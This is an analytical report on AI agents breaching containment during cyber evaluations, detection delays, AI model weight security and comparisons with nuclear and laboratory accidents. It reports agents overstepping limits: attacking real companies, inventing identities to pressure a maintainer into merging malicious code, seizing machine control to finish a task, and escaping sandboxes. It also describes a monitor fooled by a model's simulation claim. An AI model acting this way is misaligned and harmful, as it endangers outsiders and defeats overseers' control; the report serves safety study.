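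Anthropic also simulated the situation Mythos 5 had faced. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. Models may behave differently in a simulation, so these percentages are a better guide to the improvement between models than to the risk in a real test. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

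### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, a security testing contractor, built the test environments for all four Anthropic incidents. Its tests also led to break-ins by models from three other developers.

- According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told it on 29 July that a model had broken into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. This was separate from the Hugging Face case.
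- Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company after Irregular gave it internet access by mistake, as Fortune (2026) reported. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the company's internal systems.
- Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it did no damage. The model reportedly took no information either, writes Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

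Google does not consider its case an example of misalignment. Anthropic said much the same about its own incidents in July, before it ran its experiments, so Google's judgment deserves some caution until someone tests Gemini similarly.

Accounts of the mistake differ slightly. Irregular blamed human error for the overlapping name and said that some of its environments had internet access unintentionally. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the access was meant to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run such tests. Anthropic similarly calls the mistake a misunderstanding with Irregular.

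One contractor's mistakes explain all seven incidents at the four developers, so they are closer to a single containment failure than to seven independent ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular also all describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. If several developers used the same exercise, more than one of them could have counted that company as a victim.

Four companies had separately trained the models involved in these incidents, and models from all four attacked real systems when a connection was open. The problem is therefore unlikely to come from one developer's training methods.

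### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident during a cyber evaluation in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the evaluation with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations without AISI's approval.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

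AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox that protected AISI's other systems. The boundary that failed existed only in written instructions. According to OpenAI, these said which simulated networks the agents could attack and named several off-limits systems, but did not say how the agents could use the open internet.

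Whether this counts as a release therefore depends on whether an instruction counts as a barrier. Either way, the people at risk did not work for AISI or the developers. If the maintainer had approved the code, the project's users would have been the first victims.

### Damage in ordinary work

Some of the early trouble at OpenAI came from agents doing ordinary tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent in a training run was supposed to complete a spreadsheet, but it could not open the documents it needed. It tried to get them by attacking the package service, but failed. In another training task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time. The website had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time from there.

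OpenAI has described similar behavior in another model. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but the new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. One example came from an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

These cases resemble laboratory near misses, since none is known to have done lasting damage. Amazon provides a clearer example of an agent harming its developer. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated a live computing environment, causing a 13-hour interruption to a service that some cloud customers in China used to track their spending. Amazon blamed an employee whose permissions were too broad, not the agent.

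AI systems can also harm customers. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes. He later recovered the data.

Such cases are probably more common than the public record suggests. Companies seldom announce internal outages that customers don't notice, whether a person or an agent caused them. No developer has published how many hours its agents work on its own systems, so there is no way to calculate a rate.

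### Rates per run

Cyber evaluations do allow some rates, but the rates vary enormously with the choice of denominator.

| Group | Runs with unauthorized actions against outsiders | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first review | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, transcripts flagged for closer review | 7 | 9.2 million transcripts | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Anthropic, everything scanned | 7 | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
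| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 | 35 runs | 1 in 35 |

Anthropic's highest rate is about 2,900 times its lowest, although the two counts differ by only one run. In 100,000 cyber evaluation runs, a developer would expect about four harmful ones at the highest rate and almost certainly none at the lowest.

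The wide scan is a poor basis for that forecast. It covered training runs, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents (helpers that a main agent starts for part of a job). Only about 2 percent of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look. Counting the rest lowers the incident rate, just as counting office workers would lower an infection rate for laboratory staff. A wide scan did make sense for its original purpose, which was to find any missed incidents.

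The 141,006 runs in the first review are a better denominator, because Anthropic chose them as runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. But the review left out a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, including the one with the January incident. Anthropic's assessment doesn't give the size of that set, so there is no matching denominator for all seven runs.

The numerator is also debatable, because four of the first six runs repeated the same exercise and attacked the same company. Counting incidents instead of runs gives a rate of 3 in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000. The Poisson interval runs from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000, which is too narrow if a single misunderstanding caused all three incidents.

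The ideal denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent was instructed to attack something and had open internet access. AISI's 122 runs come closest and give a rate of 8 percent. The 95 percent interval of about 4 to 15 percent assumes the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity.

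The rate of unsanctioned actions also varied by model. Mythos 5 took them in 21 percent of its runs, while the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took none in 44 runs. Those five models were not necessarily safe, because by the rule of three, zero in 44 is compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent. Mythos 5 also performed worst in Anthropic's replications, so its high rate at AISI was probably not just chance.

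No comparable rate is available for the Hugging Face case. There were 700 attackers among 1,200 agents, but those 1,200 were only the agents that had already joined an unauthorized message board, and OpenAI's report doesn't give the total number of evaluation runs in that period. The case could count as one incident or as 700 harmful runs, and a table that mixed these two ways of counting would be meaningless.

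### How long detection took

| Incident | Began | Recognized by developer or tester | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first use of an outsider's login | 13 May | 20 July | 68 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months |
| Anthropic, other three incidents | April or later | 24 July | Up to almost 4 months |
| Google | May | End of July | 2 to 3 months |
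| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

The first OpenAI entry gives 20 July as the date of recognition, which may be too early. OpenAI connected its models to Hugging Face on that date, but it may have learned about the events of May only during the investigation that followed.

AISI responded fastest. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the agents had already been contacting real people for up to three days, because the team was using general network monitoring and nobody was watching the evaluation itself.

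The developers had time to intervene. Each of Anthropic's harmful runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one compromised worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. A monthly review would have missed that, but an alert could have limited the damage if someone had acted on it within an hour or two.

OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since installed, which reads the reasoning that models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But Anthropic's monitors of this kind, which review runs afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's written argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reports that its newer live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch such behavior.

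Victims did not reliably notice the break-ins either. Hugging Face detected its own, but the first two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The public often found out even later. Google learned of its incident at the end of July, but the public did not hear about it until September. Google had decided that it did not have to disclose the incident, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

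These delays are still much shorter than the five to ten years that investigators usually needed to identify the atomic spies. One reason is that AI developers often keep transcripts of what a model did, which they can search later for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. But a search can miss incidents if it isn't thorough. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to choose which transcripts to check, and the agents overlooked the set that contained the January incident. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR. The scan of 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which makes Anthropic's count more trustworthy than that of any developer that has not searched its old tests.

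## What has been taken from AI developers, and how well are their models protected?

An employee has stolen trade secrets from an AI developer, a hacker has copied internal discussions, and contractors have used a restricted model without permission. Developers also accuse rivals of training on millions of outputs from the developers' models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have lost the weights of any closed model, meaning one that outsiders can use but not download. OpenAI's and Anthropic's weights are probably safe from most criminals, but not from a capable state that tries hard to steal them.

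These losses differ in what the taker gains and in what the developer can do afterward.

| What the developer loses | What the taker gains | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The whole model, to run without safeguards | No |
| Trade secrets and code | Help in building a rival model | No |
| Control over who uses a restricted model | Answers, for as long as access lasts | Yes |
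| Outputs used for distillation | An imitation, usually weaker | Only by preventing further collection |

### Trade secrets

The best-documented theft was at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models, not the models' weights. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

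Google discovered the uploads about 19 months after the first one, by searching the records of Ding's network activity. It searched them because it learned in December 2023 that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. On 20 August the judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting Ding of espionage but upholding the theft convictions. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the theft convictions, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's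 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data was involved. *The New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024.

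Some accusations remain unproven. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files after accepting a job at OpenAI.

### Contractors and Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic found a flaw in a data collection platform and used it to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. The key worked for several models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking.

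The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and the contractors could access Mythos Preview for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and ended the access within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) warns that contractors could still have saved the model's outputs to train another one.

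Anthropic found a much larger gap on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models while the biological filters were off. The contractors were authorized to use the models, but Anthropic had left their vetting to outside vendors. It acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have gotten a job with one of those vendors.

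The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. But Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and another model later read them and flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors who were deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Discovering the problem with the setting made Anthropic think it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about.

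### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Disputes arise when a rival does it against the owner's terms, often through false accounts or through resellers in countries where the service is available.

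Whether distillation is theft is debatable, because the developer sold the outputs and still has its weights and code. But a distilled model can pick up dangerous abilities from the original without its safeguards.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September a US government agency warned about distillation by six companies based in China.

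These accusations rest mostly on account records that only the developers can see, and the developers have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals. The records are still good evidence that someone collected outputs on a large scale. They are weaker evidence of how much this improved the models of the rivals, who also do capable research of their own.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if the attacker collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and ends up with a model noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Even if each transcript contained 100 exchanges, 16 million exchanges would amount to 160,000 transcripts, about 16 times that minimum.

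A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful to a rival, so Anthropic shows customers only a summary of it. For Claude Fable 5, it also began shortening and rewording the comments the model writes between tool uses. To test these defenses, Anthropic trained other models on Claude's transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

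Anthropic expects that as it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing its models' weights will become more attractive by comparison.

### Weights that have leaked

Other companies have lost control of their models' weights. In October 2022 hackers took source code and image-generating models from NovelAI, a small American company, and the files soon appeared online. In March 2023 someone publicly posted the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said it was an old model leaked by an employee of an early customer.

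None of the three was among the most capable models of its time, and Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders, so these cases are a poor guide to how often someone could take a leading model from its developer's own systems. The public learned of all three because someone posted the files, which a state that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to do.

### RAND's five levels

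Eleven developers' safety policies cover the security of model weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The usual scale for comparing that security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. Each level describes the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
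|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists for years, up to $1 billion |

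The difference between levels 3 and 4 is partly money, but a state can also intercept communications, protect its hackers from prosecution, and recruit or threaten employees. It may know of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker and therefore unfixed.

The levels cover every route to the weights, including burglary and bribery, so one successful hack doesn't determine a developer's rating. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security company, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), so this was a test, not a theft. Their team was much smaller than the ten people at level 3, but the break-in doesn't show that three people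 could have taken the weights, because getting into a company's systems is only a first step toward them.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3?

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. Reuters could not independently confirm the report.

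Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outside assessor can't see whether a company applies its controls consistently and may miss some controls altogether. But the lack of access could have biased the rating in either direction, since an outside assessor would also miss internal mistakes such as the eleven months without biological filters.

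The objection has little bearing on whether Anthropic could stop a state, because Anthropic has written that it could not reliably do so. Its August risk report discusses the protections it calls ASL-3 (Anthropic's own standard, not RAND's level 3), which it designed to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. ASL-3 does not cover "sophisticated insiders" or states that use new chains of zero-day attacks. Anthropic added that no leading developer could stop such attackers.

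In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" refers to their access, not their skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right job would qualify. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, so excluding these insiders could by itself put Anthropic just below that level. The excluded group also includes the kind of person behind most of the known thefts from nuclear programs.

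The February report describes ten controls, and the August report lists the same ones. Several would make theft by an insider harder even though Anthropic doesn't promise to prevent it:

- A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights.
- Staff with special privileges on the cloud systems must log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject commands from unapproved locations, even if the person sending them has a valid password.
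- Limits on outgoing data slow down any attempt to copy the weights, which take up several terabytes.

Limiting how fast data can leave the network is especially useful because model files are so large. Copying a hypothetical two-terabyte model would take less than half an hour at 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days at a limit of 10 megabits per second. That would give a security team time to notice, but it would not help if the thief could raise the limit or carry the data out on a drive.

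Outsiders can't judge how well the ten controls work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of them from the public version of the August report. That makes sense, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it means outsiders must largely trust the company's account of its security.

Anthropic's current protection is also weaker than the company thinks the industry will eventually need. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 for models that can replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The recommendation is for all developers, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

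According to Anthropic, its models have not reached either threshold, so it is not falling short of its own recommendation. But it has also changed the first threshold, on weapons, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may already do that. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic would find it much harder to argue that level 4 can wait. thezvi thinks ASL-3 is already inadequate, particularly because Anthropic has an unreleased model that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

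*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI developers have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to defend against espionage by states. The head of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, said technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries. Rosen wants developers to disconnect their systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). These measures would also slow down research.

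### What the lack of a confirmed theft can show

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals on the developer's machines, so nobody will find them missing. The more likely a theft would be to become public, the more reassuring it is that none has been confirmed.

Suppose an analyst initially estimates a 30 percent chance that someone has stolen a particular company's weights. If four out of five such thefts would be public by now, the lack of news lowers that chance to about 8 percent. If only one in five would be public, the chance falls only to about 26 percent.

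For thefts by criminals or activists, the first figure is probably closer, because these groups tend to publish what they take, sell it or demand a ransom. A state would probably keep quiet, as the CIA's investigators recognized when they considered how long their own loss might have stayed hidden. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore reassuring mainly about the attackers whom developers can already stop.

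Thefts from AI developers will probably be easier to detect than those from the Manhattan Project were. A multi-terabyte transfer is easier to notice than a few sketches in a courier's pocket, and a company can search its network records years later, as Google did with Ding's. Anyone who stole a leading model would also need a lot of expensive hardware to run it for many users, and that hardware would be hard to hide from every intelligence agency.

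But monitoring has gaps even in sensitive places. Anthropic disclosed in August that an employee had started AI agents on a group of machines with very sensitive resources, where nobody was monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents. Staff found out only because one agent deleted a large number of other jobs. Quietly copying a file would not have caused such a disruption, though separate limits on network traffic might still have caught a transfer of weights.

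A company that detects a theft may not announce it. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

Distillation makes it even harder for outsiders to detect that a model's weights were stolen. If a rival released a model that answered suspiciously like Claude, the resemblance could come from training on Claude's outputs rather than from stolen weights.

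## Do rates from weapons programs and laboratories carry over to AI developers?

Rates of insider theft carry over best, because a disloyal employee with access to secrets poses much the same problem for an AI developer as for a weapons program. Rates of staff deaths don't carry over at all. AI containment fails for many of the same reasons as laboratory containment, but a failure rate per laboratory is little help in estimating failures at a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

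### The argument from analogy

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Weapons programs and high-containment laboratories had accidents and thefts at certain rates.
2. AI developers resemble them in the ways that caused those accidents and thefts.
3. AI developers should therefore expect similar rates.

Premise 1 is fairly well supported for thefts of nuclear secrets, where the rate is roughly 2 percent per program per year. It is weaker for laboratory infections, because the two American estimates differ by a factor of about 25.

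The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a year of operation involves about as much risky activity in both settings. A Titan II silo held one missile, whereas Anthropic's first review of its cyber evaluations covered 141,006 runs. Even if AI developers resembled weapons programs in every other way, a rate per year would not carry over without an adjustment for the amount of risky activity.

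### Where the resemblance holds

AI developers most closely resemble weapons programs and laboratories in their dependence on insiders. Klaus Fuchs, A. Q. Khan and Linwei Ding all took secrets that their employers had trusted them with. Anthropic's current security standard doesn't cover insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process its model weights.

AI developers also face rivalry similar to that between weapons programs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would leak about as fast as secrets did from the wartime bomb program, so rivals would stay close behind.

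People in both fields have also worked with hazards they did not fully understand. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb misjudged its fuel, and nobody at OpenAI planned for test agents to turn a package service into a message board.

AI testing, where the sandbox is often the main protection, may rely more on a single barrier than most weapons work did. American bombs had several safety devices, although the anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk apparently depended on one filter.

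AI developers are only partly as secretive as weapons programs. Scott Sagan's chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* argues that secret nuclear programs are less safe because few people can monitor them and nobody outside can challenge them. The Soviet Union took 29 years to acknowledge the explosion that killed Marshal Nedelin. OpenAI hid its 2023 breach for more than a year, but it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in within a day or so of connecting it to its own models.

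*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct recent case that AI developers resemble organizations that had disasters. "Normalization of deviance" is a term from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous.

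Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organizational divisions that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee. They find all four at AI developers. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI decided to let a test continue after an alert, which fits the pattern, although a single decision could also be an ordinary mistake.

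This evidence supports a resemblance but does not establish a rate. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how such failures happen, not how often. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* describes the same weakness in accident investigations. Investigators find that a plant had conditions A and B and blame them for the accident, but nobody checks whether other plants had A and B without an accident.

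Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it covered. One was aviation, so an industry can evidently have all these pressures and still have a very low accident rate.

### Six differences and their effects

| Difference | Effect on the estimate for AI developers |
|---|---|
| A thief can copy model weights in full | More harm per theft; unclear effect on frequency |
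| The hazard doesn't physically expose staff | Almost no staff deaths; outsiders may be harmed first |
| Developers run very large numbers of tests | More incidents per year, even at a low rate per test |
| An AI agent can search for a way out | More escapes, and more that share a cause |
| Staff can patch software and search its logs quickly | Fewer repeats and faster detection |
| AI can help defenders | Fewer incidents, unless attackers gain more |

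Copying matters because a thief with a model's weights has the whole model and needs only computers to run it. Nuclear secrets were only part of a weapon, so the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium after it obtained an American bomb design. Sastry and colleagues, in another work that Hatz reviews, point out that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The effect on the success rate of thefts is less clear, because several terabytes are harder to smuggle out than a sketch.

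A large number of tests can outweigh a big improvement in safety. At Anthropic's rate of 1 harmful run in 23,500, a million similar runs would include about 43 harmful ones. If better safeguards made each run 100 times safer, there would still be about a 35 percent chance of at least one harmful run in a million.

The biggest difference from the laboratory record is that an AI agent can try one gap in containment after another, while a germ escapes if air, water or a person happens to carry it through one. OpenAI's agents also left notes that helped other agents. A barrier that held against last year's models may therefore fail against this year's, even if the barrier hasn't changed. These differences also undermine the usual statistics, which assume that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate.

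Faster repairs are a reason to expect a lower rate of harm at AI developers. Soviet plants took years to replace their wide tanks, while OpenAI rebuilt its package service in about a day. But its agents soon reached the internet again, and closing one gap doesn't help much if the agent can find another.

AI probably helps defenders most with work too large for any human team, such as reading the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned. But attackers use AI too, and an AI search can miss an incident, as Anthropic's first search did. The net effect could go either way, so AI's help to defenders is a poor reason to lower an estimate in advance.

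### Are serious accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned for or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other quickly and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

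His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things failed. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. He thinks they are rare and that most accidents have simpler, preventable causes. Catastrophes are rarer still because many conditions have to coincide. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because the wind, the time of day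 or the number of people nearby was different. The theory therefore doesn't supply a rate, only a prediction that effort alone will not bring the rate to zero.

High-reliability researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and argued that some organizations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarizes what these organizations seemed to share, including leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and authority for the people closest to a problem to act on it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes similar habits for AI researchers, along with public audits.

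*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both theories. Perrow's chart of industries puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining ranks low on the chart but has a long history of deaths. Perrow admitted that he may have judged some industries' complexity partly by how many accidents they had.

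The high-reliability researchers chose organizations with good safety records and then attributed those records to whatever the organizations did. By La Porte's own account, people in these organizations knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing" and used stable processes. Safety was often the purpose of the job, as it is for air traffic controllers. AI developers understand their models poorly, replace them often, and make money from capability. The safety record of aircraft carriers is therefore weak evidence that AI developers can match it.

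One practice from aircraft carriers may still transfer. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because aborting is nearly always safe, so the sailor doesn't need to understand the whole situation. Stopping an AI test is usually safe too. The UK AI Security Institute stopped every run of its evaluation within an hour of an alert. A developer could let any employee stop a test, though this would lose some research time. Stopping a test would not help after a theft, because nobody can recall a copied file.

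Leveson and colleagues prefer to design a hazard out rather than rely on backups or culture. The nuclear record supports this approach, since narrow tanks helped make criticality accidents rarer. A test network with no connection to the internet would similarly protect outsiders from a careless contractor.

### What Sagan found in the nuclear archives

Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records on American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory because, if the high-reliability researchers were right about any organization, they should have been right about the American military. It was disciplined and professional, civilians kept it under firm control, and it had every reason to prevent an accident.

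Sagan found many more close calls than the public had known about. His chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* describes three from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles, then launched the tenth on a test that it had scheduled before the crisis. Nobody seems to have considered that Soviet observers might mistake the test for an attack.
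- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without authorization. Someone later altered the evidence to hide this from senior commanders.
- On 28 October, air defense officers heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a tape that simulated an attack.

The military did not change the relevant procedures after any of the three, and it repeated many of the same risky operations during a nuclear alert in 1973. Sagan attributes this partly to senior officers protecting themselves by blaming junior ones, who learn not to report mistakes.

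Sagan also found that a backup can create a new danger. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling over its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to check whether a loss of contact meant an attack. If the bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had exploded, the explosion would have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan extended this reasoning to security guards. Extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure if one of them is a thief, if each leaves the work to the others, or if managers feel safe enough to take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects.

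AI monitors can fail in a similar way. The monitor meant to catch Claude Mythos 5's errors accepted the model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation.

Perrow concludes that Sagan's evidence counts against high-reliability theory, but Sagan's own verdict is less one-sided. His book, as quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, concludes that the military performed "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should have expected. Leveson and colleagues add that a long list of near misses could show either how lucky the military was or how well its defenses worked.

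The archives show that a clean public record can hide many close calls and that organizations don't reliably learn from them. Criticality accidents fell steeply, however, which is evidence that organizations sometimes do learn. They may have learned from these accidents because the accidents killed workers and shut plants, while the incidents of 1962 hurt nobody and were easy to conceal. Most AI incidents so far have also caused no physical injuries, but the victims are often other companies, which can make the incidents public.

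### The critics' case

Hatz collects the main objections to the nuclear analogy. Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour note that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart stresses that AI is digital and hard to detect. Several of these critics note that private companies, not states, do most AI research. Sepasspour adds that AI is developing quickly and unpredictably, and Boudreaux and colleagues add that people still disagree about how dangerous it is.

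These critics mostly object to proposals for treaties and agencies, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so some of their points apply more than others to accident and theft rates. A model's ordinary uses, such as writing advertisements, matter little to someone stealing it. Private ownership matters more, because companies lack a state's powers to vet employees. Sepasspour's point about speed is the most damaging, because a rate is useful only if next year's hazard resembles last year's.

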